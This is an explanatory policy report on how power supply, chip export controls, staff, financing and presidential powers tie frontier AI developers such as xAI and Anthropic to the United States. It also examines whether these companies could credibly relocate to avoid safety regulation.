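In April the NAACP sued xAI under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private parties enforce the law. The next month it asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits and pollution controls, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported. The Justice Department sided with xAI in June. A Pentagon official said the military had used a version of Grok, xAI's model, in attacks on Iran, and that hindering xAI would impair national security, according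 to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the federal government could join the case but not end it. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her reasoning that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. She also wrote that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. On October 30 she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules.

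Neither ruling is a final judgment, and at the end of October the judge had not decided whether to stop the turbines. MDEQ replied that it was not a party to the case and the ruling did not bind it (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). By November 30 the federal government had asked the court for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the lawsuit (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

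While the lawsuit went on, the number of temporary turbines rose to 69. In July the company agreed with MDEQ on a timetable for removing all of them (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*, 2026). Begeek gives July 2027 as the end date. MDEQ normally allows such turbines to run for up to 12 months, but it gave some of them five more months because the permanent turbines were late. Opponents of the permanent plant challenged its permit, but the permit board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

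Colossus 2 has become the largest AI data center by Epoch's estimates despite the disputes, and fines are unlikely to slow its growth much. SpaceXAI told investors that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million for starting construction in Southaven without water permits, which is 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend on a data center there. A court order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, because the 27 in the original complaint alone had a capacity equal to about half of Colossus 2's IT power in June.

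Most of the pressure on xAI came from a private organization. Governments with authority over the site were reluctant to use it. Mississippi let the turbines run, the Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, and the turbines kept running after EPA gave its view in January. By putting its power plant in Mississippi, xAI also came under a different state's air regulator without moving its data center out of Tennessee.

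### How firmly power ties a project to one place

A developer may spend very little on a grid connection before a site has power. PJM charges an initial deposit of $25,000 for the studies required before an existing power plant can serve a co-located data center. FERC rejected PJM's attempt to double the deposit because PJM didn't explain the increase. A developer can also apply in several places and build wherever power is available first. Another option, examined in a later section, is to split a training run between sites that each have less power.

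A developer that leaves a site while waiting for a grid connection loses mostly time. Suppose a connection takes 55 months everywhere and the developer has already waited 40. It would get power in 15 months if it stayed and in 55 if it started again elsewhere, so leaving would delay it by 40 months. At the invented value of $1 billion a month from the earlier example, that delay would cost $40 billion, far more than the developer is likely to have spent on the connection. But if it could open a gas-powered site elsewhere in 16 months, about the time Colossus 2 took to reach 946 MW, leaving would delay it by only one month and cost $1 billion. This assumes turbines are available and the new state's regulators are as accommodating as Mississippi's, and a developer can't count on either.

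Once a site has power, its developer can't move the grid connection elsewhere and may owe minimum payments or upgrade costs for years. An owner could recover some of its money by selling the site, though, because working connections are scarce and raise a site's value.

On-site generation makes it easier for a developer to move. The developer can tow trailer-mounted turbines to another site, and could probably sell permanent ones easily while manufacturers have such long waiting lists. It could not take the pipeline or the air permit with it.

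With either kind of supply, how much computing a departing developer loses depends on how quickly a rule takes effect. If a government can shut the old site at once, the developer loses months or years of computing. If companies have five years to comply, they have time to connect a replacement somewhere else, even if connecting it takes the 55 months Epoch gives.

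## Chips and export controls

Chips are easy to ship, but a frontier developer needs more of them every year and only a few companies can make them. The United States can require a license for advanced AI chips almost wherever they are made, and taking them out of the country counts as an export even if their owner doesn't change. But at the end of 2026 an American developer could take its chips to Canada, Japan or most of Europe without a license. For now, chips tie developers to the United States and its allies as a group much more than to the United States alone.

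### Who makes the chips

At each stage of making an AI chip, a developer has very few suppliers to choose from:

- Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market. Google and Amazon also design chips, mainly for their own data centers.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the processors for all three.
- TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which project a pattern onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes them.
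- The processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

A developer that designed its own chip would not need Nvidia but would still need the other suppliers. Even Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has depended on them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that TSMC made the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors. It also lists memory from Samsung and equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

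A developer that moved abroad with all its chips could keep training models on them, but it would fall behind if it couldn't buy more. If its computing capacity stayed the same while the world's AI computing capacity grew at the rate Epoch estimates, its share of the total after a year would be only 30% of what it had been. Whoever can stop new sales therefore has leverage over the developer for as long as the industry keeps growing. This pressure builds slowly, though, so a company six months from finishing a model could probably finish it on the chips it had.

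### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists the goods that need an export license. It classifies AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the user. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means it will normally refuse them.

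The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An export is any shipment out of the United States, whether or not anyone sells the item. An American developer shipping its own chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi would need a license, just as Nvidia would to sell chips there. The developer couldn't avoid the license requirement by sending the chips through France, because the second leg would be a reexport. If the developer rented the chips, their owner would have to agree to the move and get any license needed.

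Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, and many of these chips never enter the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in factories whose equipment depends on either. Practically every advanced chip factory uses such equipment. A developer that moved to Europe and ordered chips directly from TSMC would still be buying goods under American jurisdiction.

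*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) added to this rule in December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the changes also brought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under control. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise, for example because its designer is on an approved list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An AI developer that designs its own chips would also face that presumption.

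BIS can change the controls quickly. The 2018 act lets it issue a final rule without prior notice or public comment. It can also tell a single company by letter that particular exports now need a license, as it did in 2022 with Nvidia's best chips for China.

### The diffusion rule and its rescission

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule.

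The rule would have let a large American company get a general authorization to build data centers abroad, provided it kept at least half of its AI computing capacity in the United States. The company could have placed no more than a quarter of its capacity outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have put up to 500,000 of them in Britain or Japan, but only 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

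Those limits never took effect. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The older requirements stayed in place. They covered exports to about 40 countries, and exports anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country.

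The Trump administration then approved some large sales under those older requirements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A developer can therefore get American chips in the Gulf, but only with the US government's permission.

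### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026, by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

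The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, the same as the H100. Nvidia's B200 and B300, the chips in Colossus 2, are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 by Epoch's measure, which puts their TPP at about 40,000, far above the limit.

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify that the sales won't delay orders from American customers and that shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips. The buyer has to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

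Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark these chips as approved but not shipped. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping them by November 17 without giving a public reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing also restricts these imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. A developer that moved to China might therefore need permission from both the U.S. and Chinese governments for each shipment.

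### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centers outside China. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this was an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS has considered public comments. BIS scheduled it to take effect on publication, expected on November 19.

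The rule requires a license for covered chips going to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than 0.1% of Colossus 2's capacity. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work among buildings. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

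The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the exemption, but one that only built a data center there would keep it.

For a developer with its headquarters in the United States, the position at the end of November 2026 was roughly this:

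| Where the developer wants to put advanced chips | License |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan, most of Europe | Usually none |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | None if the developer meets the reporting requirements |
| The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and other countries among the original 40 or so | Required |
| China | Required. Case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips, presumption of denial for better ones |

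In any of these places, the developer would also need a license if it planned to provide Chinese companies with more computing than the threshold allows.

So export controls do little at present to stop an American developer from moving to another rich democracy. In the inequality from the first section, such a move adds nothing to L for lost access to chips. It may still add a risk of losing access later, because BIS could extend the license requirement to the new host country at short notice. The next section discusses whether the government would use that power to block a company's departure.

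### Huawei as an alternative supplier

American leverage over chips would be weaker if a developer could buy good ones elsewhere, and Huawei is the most likely alternative. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of the largest sites that use its chips, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. They worked this out in three steps:

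1. They found the buildings that probably house AI chips. Satellite images showed four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, which could support 286 MW of IT power. Water vapor above a cooling tower and colored traces of moving fans indicated that three of the four were operating.
2. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
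3. They converted the chips into H100 equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.76 of an H100 on the basis of Huawei's disclosures.

The power estimate is the best supported. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch compared it with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). The chip estimate is less certain because nobody outside the site can see what is in the racks. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 13% of Colossus 2, even assuming the Colossus 2 figure is exact. Using Epoch's higher estimate for Colossus 2 from late November would lower the central estimate of that share to 5.5%.

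The 7% also combines a difference in chips with a difference in site size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power in use at 170 MW, after allowing for empty racks and an unopened building. That is 18% of the 946 MW at Colossus 2. Horinger gets about 480 H100 equivalents from each megawatt, 40% as much as Colossus 2. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 7%. If Huawei could fill the same halls with Nvidia's B200s and B300s, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100 equivalents, still less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Export controls may be partly why Huawei has built less, since data centers are useless without chips, but the satellite images can't establish that.

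Horinger probably isn't China's largest AI data center either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100 equivalents, or 11% of Colossus 2, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch searched the main Chinese hubs for other large sites but could have missed one, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Epoch's database covered only 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that a chip's usefulness depends on its memory and software as well as its operations per second.

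The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Horinger accounts for less than 2% of that. The total includes about a million H100 equivalents that the companies use remotely in foreign data centers, and the institute expected this remote use to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It also expected chips designed in the United States to provide about 65% of China's total in 2027. The study came out before the November rule, which restricts this kind of remote use. China's position is therefore much better than the 7% suggests, but much of it depends on American chips that Washington can try to cut off.

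Huawei's own output is a better guide to whether a developer could do without American chips. Epoch AI estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2026 would have less than 4% of the total computing power of those Nvidia sold, according to the same ServerNews article. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had an additional ten times its domestic supply of HBM, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

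A developer that left the United States for anywhere but China would struggle to buy Huawei's chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company couldn't meet demand even within China and had no plan for full international sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei does sell small quantities in some countries. Its newer chips are also not clearly catching up with Nvidia's. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, should reach 7.2 quadrillion operations per second at the precision often used for training, while Nvidia's 2026 chip, the R200, should reach 17.5 quadrillion.

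Developers in China seem to prefer Huawei's chips for inference. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plan to train models on them. Epoch's projection for the next building at Horinger implies that each 950DT has about half the computing capacity of an H100, so DeepSeek's chips would together have about as much capacity as all of Horinger had in November. The plan depends on how quickly Huawei can make the chips.

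Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones despite having far fewer chips. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage in computing power for AI training at about 16 to 1, but found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only about six and a half months. It attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Smuggling also gets some controlled chips to buyers who could not get a license. A developer that lost access to American chips might therefore stay fairly close to the frontier, at least while others kept building stronger models it could learn from, but it would have a much harder time leading.

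### How dependable the controls are

The obvious weakness of export controls is that they change with the administration, and sometimes within one. In less than two years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published limits on computing held abroad, abandoned them, relaxed its policy on H200s and then tightened the rules for foreign data centers. In November 2025 it also suspended for a year a rule that extended controls to the affiliates of certain listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). How officials apply a rule can matter as much as its wording. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

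Relaxing export controls can also have lasting effects, because a later administration couldn't easily get back chips that had already reached China. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The licenses approved by May covered less than a third of that, and China's own import restrictions kept many of the chips out.

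This makes it risky for a safety regulator to count on the controls for years ahead, but a company planning to leave faces the same uncertainty. Suppose a European developer had begun a data center in Malaysia in July 2025, just after BIS dropped the diffusion rule, and needed sixteen months to open the first buildings. BIS would have imposed a new license requirement in the month they opened. The central requirement, a license to send the best chips to China, has also lasted since October 2022 under presidents of both parties, although its strictness has varied.

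Another objection is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chips for national security, not AI safety. BIS (2023) said it tightened the controls that year to restrict China's ability to modernize its military. Its January 2026 rule cites American leadership in AI. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November 2026 rule.

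The purpose of the export controls matters less than it seems to a company deciding whether to leave. If moving to a certain country would cut off a developer's chip supply, the developer will be more willing to accept a safety inspection at home, whatever the reason for the controls. The purpose matters much more when the government decides whether to cut off the chips. An administration that wants American companies to lead in AI would probably hesitate to do that to one of them for objecting to a safety rule, especially if the company was moving to an ally. It might well prefer a leading developer in Canada with American chips to one that falls behind Chinese rivals.

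BIS could also use licenses to regulate conduct directly. A Chinese buyer of H200s must already limit who can train and run models on them, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from certain countries. These conditions come close to what a safety regulator might want because they govern how a data center operates, but they control who uses the chips, not what a model can do. A license requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities would probably be easiest to defend for those with military uses, such as cyberattacks. Even then, it would apply only to chips that need an export license, so it wouldn't cover a developer training in Texas on chips that stay there.

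## People, money and moving a whole company

A developer that left the United States completely would have to move its staff and find new lenders. The staff are few, and many could move fairly easily. The money would be much harder to replace, and the US government could probably block an open departure anyway. The government has less reason to stop a developer that keeps its headquarters in the country and builds more of its data centers abroad.

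### A small workforce

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The figures come from its prospectus, the disclosure document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. The company has its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

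The best-known figures on where AI researchers work are several years old. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced researchers whose papers were accepted at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, but 47% had earned their first degree in China and only 18% in the United States. Conference authors are an imperfect proxy for the people who can design a huge training run, but the gap between where researchers studied and where they work suggests that many have already changed countries and could do so again.

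Visas give a government some power over these people. According to IANS, Anthropic's prospectus mentions "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" as a possible form of hostile government action. But canceling visas is a poor way to keep a company in the country, because the researchers would have to leave and the company could rehire them in London or Toronto.

Employees also have a large financial stake in Anthropic. On June 30, 2026, the company's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and about $48 billion of that was in options the holders could not yet exercise. If Anthropic moved, employees who refused to go would probably lose the options they hadn't earned. But a move that endangered the company's chip supply would reduce the value of everyone's options, so employees would have good reason to oppose it.

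Researchers can take a lot of knowledge with them when they leave a company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and five years later it is one of OpenAI's main rivals. But they built the company in San Francisco, with mostly American computing and a great deal of American money. A similar group starting in Paris would know how to train a frontier model but would still have to find the chips and the capital.

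### Who pays for the computing

Much of the money for frontier AI has come from the profits of a few American companies, but those profits may soon be too small to cover the spending. Epoch AI fitted trends to quarterly filings from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, covering the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. It found that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On these trends, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for a year after that, spending would be about 1.4 times cash flow, and the companies would have to find about 28% of the money elsewhere.

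This is a simple extrapolation, and the companies differ a lot. Oracle had already crossed by June 2026, while Microsoft would not cross until the third quarter of 2028 on its own trend. All five were still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its useful life.

Some of them have already turned to outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. The five companies are also leasing more of their infrastructure, according to FactSet (2026).

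Developers without a profitable older business have always depended on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind one set of Anthropic projects. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, which include funds managed by Apollo, an American investment firm. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, covers part of the loss.

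| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The lenders in group B charge 2.75 percentage points more than those in A2, partly because they are repaid last. Broadcom's promise is therefore worth at most 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centers to house chips for Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, stops paying rent.

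Epoch concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, but that conclusion is about a company building in the United States with Broadcom and Google behind it. A developer that moved would have to find equally strong backers elsewhere. It also couldn't take the TPUs with it, because it doesn't own them and the lenders hold them as collateral. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold, and someone else could keep using them.

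These projects are a small part of what Anthropic owes. Its prospectus discloses $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). About half of that falls due by 2030. Mint names eight companies with large contracts, seven of them American and one, Nscale, British. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, about a seventh of its commitments. If Anthropic left and managed to cancel or pass on nine-tenths of these commitments, it would still owe about $90 billion for computing it might no longer be allowed to use.

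American stock markets have supplied money on the same scale. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York on November 19, 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June, and an option for extra shares later took the total to $86 billion. No other company has raised more than $26.5 billion in an initial public offering (IPO). Saudi Aramco's record sale in Riyadh in 2019 raised $25.6 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's total. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from a group including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. All six sell Anthropic computing or chips, or make parts for them, so a dispute with these investors could also damage its relations with suppliers.

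The new shareholders couldn't easily stop Anthropic from moving. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust generally elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders who disliked a move could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money for its next data center.

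### Could the president stop a company from leaving?

Redwood Research considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether. It couldn't keep renting computers from Amazon or Google, because the government could order them to cut it off. It would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including model weights. Redwood argues that the president could block most of this with two existing powers, neither of which needs a vote in Congress:

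- Export controls cover the chips.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

A frontier developer is very unlikely to succeed in leaving the United States secretly. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while the developer would need to move millions out of buildings that are easy to watch. It could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood thinks it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead.

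The argument about chips is strong, although the government would first have to require licenses for shipments to most allied countries. It could do that within days, but a developer that had already moved its hardware would lose access only to new chips.

The US government has already applied export controls to models themselves. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own staff abroad, from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off worldwide, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.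 In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of future models.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export control law directly against AI models. Anthropic wasn't trying to leave, but an order that stops employees abroad from using a model would presumably also stop the company from sending the model's weights to a new headquarters in Paris. The government got its concessions in eighteen days through an agreement, so the episode is weak evidence of what a court would have allowed.

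IEEPA requires a threat that comes at least largely from outside the United States, and a company's decision to leave is a domestic event. The government would probably say that the threat was foreign control of advanced AI, and Redwood expects a broad reading of the law to cover this. The law also requires a foreign interest, which is easier to show because even renting an office abroad involves a foreign landlord. Redwood argues that the court ruling against President Trump's tariffs doesn't apply because tariffs are taxes and a ban is not. That seems right, as the act expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions.

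But the act exempts "information or informational materials", except some already under export controls. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information. The government would have a better case if it had put the weights under export controls first, as it did with Fable and Mythos.

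The argument is weakest on employees. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel, and Redwood accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money. Redwood thinks what they remember wouldn't be enough to compete with American companies. This is probably true over a year or two, because they would have to rebuild software and train new models with little computing power. Anthropic's own rise makes the claim less convincing over five years, if the group could get chips.

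The president's power is greatest over money. Almost every large international bank needs access to the American financial system, and few would risk losing it to keep one customer. A company under a full asset freeze would struggle even to pay salaries.

Whether a president would go this far depends on politics. Redwood compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, moving to Canada. It expects weeks of front-page coverage and strong support for blocking the move, even if the destination were an ally. It notes that Washington used secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country, to make European firms comply with its policy on Iran. The administration has been more willing to allow chip sales abroad, but those sales leave Nvidia's profits and jobs in the United States.

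Redwood is probably right about a sudden, public departure. It says less about a gradual one, but expects "substantial backlash" if a company slowly moved its employees and data centers abroad. The backlash depends on when officials decide that ordinary foreign expansion has become an exit.

### Threats to leave

Redwood concludes that AI companies can't use relocation as a bargaining chip. OpenAI has raised the possibility of leaving, or of others leaving, at least three times:

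| What OpenAI said or considered | What the government did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023: chief executive Sam Altman said it might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act | Adopted the act in 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models | Stayed, and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 |
| August 2024: it wrote that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state | The governor vetoed the bill, then signed a narrower law a year later | Stayed |
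| September 2025: the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked its corporate restructuring | The state attorney general accepted the restructuring in October 2025, with conditions | Denied any plan to leave, then committed to staying |

OpenAI didn't leave in any of these cases, and Altman took back his remark about Europe within days. The company got much of what it wanted in California both times, but it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Many other companies and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

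None of these cases involved leaving the United States. Altman was talking about withdrawing a product from a foreign market, and the two California cases were about moving to another state. Redwood's argument doesn't weaken threats like those, because the president has no reason to use export controls against a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin, and might welcome the move if he disliked the rule it was escaping. A president willing to block exits would help a federal safety regulator, but a state regulator would have to rely on the reach of its own laws.

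A company's threat to leave can also work if officials wrongly believe it could move cheaply. In 2024 a governor could not easily tell whether OpenAI would move, and he had much more to lose from being wrong than a legislator with one vote among many.

### Building abroad without leaving

In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, some Europeans suggested that the company should move to Europe. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht thinks this misunderstands frontier developers, which depend above all on computing power, and that no group of democracies outside the United States could offer Anthropic enough of it in time. Europe's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips in total, while Anthropic was getting about a million from Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes the New Carlisle site. Europe's planned "AI gigafactories" would open in 2028 at the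 earliest.

The comparison leaves out private data centers, which makes Europe look somewhat weaker than it is. But American cloud companies own many of those data centers, so a developer fleeing the US government would gain little by renting from them. Leicht also doubts that Anthropic could keep using its American computers from abroad, because Washington could restrict remote access as well as exports.

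His other objection is that Anthropic wanted to be the first large AI developer to sell shares to the public, and moving would have meant starting the process again on a weaker exchange. Later events fit this fairly well. Anthropic stayed, listed in New York eight months later and raised a record sum.

Leicht opposes even making Anthropic a public offer. The US government knows that the company can't leave, so an offer would give Anthropic no extra bargaining power. Anthropic would have to reject the offer loudly to avoid looking disloyal.

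He instead wants American developers to place "a sizeable minority" of their computing, business and government work in allied democracies. This would give a host country some leverage. If allied countries together hosted 10% of the world's inference capacity, they could disrupt the global supply of AI by switching that capacity off, and could use that threat to stop a developer from cutting off their access to its models. They would also collect some corporate tax. The developer would depend less on one government, but would give a second government power over part of its business.

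Leicht suggests that allied governments attract this investment by offering long public contracts, money from pension and sovereign wealth funds, faster permits for data centers and power plants, lower corporate taxes, and exemptions from copyright and data protection rules. One would expect such concessions if AI companies can choose between countries.

Leicht thinks that Washington would accept such a plan if allies presented it as investment in American companies, but Redwood expects resistance even to a slow shift. The export rules in force at the end of November 2026 support Leicht's view because they leave American developers largely free to build in allied countries. However, according to IANS, Anthropic warned investors that future export controls could limit where it builds, and the abandoned diffusion rule would have done so.

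Rapid growth lets a developer shift its computing abroad quickly, even if it only moves new capacity. Suppose a developer has 10% of its computing outside the United States, expands its total computing 3.3-fold each year, which is the industry's rate, and puts 30% of its new capacity abroad. After two years, about 28% of its computing would be abroad. This foreign capacity would be three times the developer's original worldwide total.

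If the company then broke with Washington, it would lose the other 72% of its capacity at once and would probably get no new American chips. It might still have enough to train a good model, but its rivals would have grown just as fast and kept all their capacity. Foreign capacity makes leaving less ruinous, so a threat to leave could become credible again over several years. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to act while the foreign sites still looked like normal business.

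### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that prompted Leicht's essay began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk, and did so formally four days later, on March 3, 2026. The government could then forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products.

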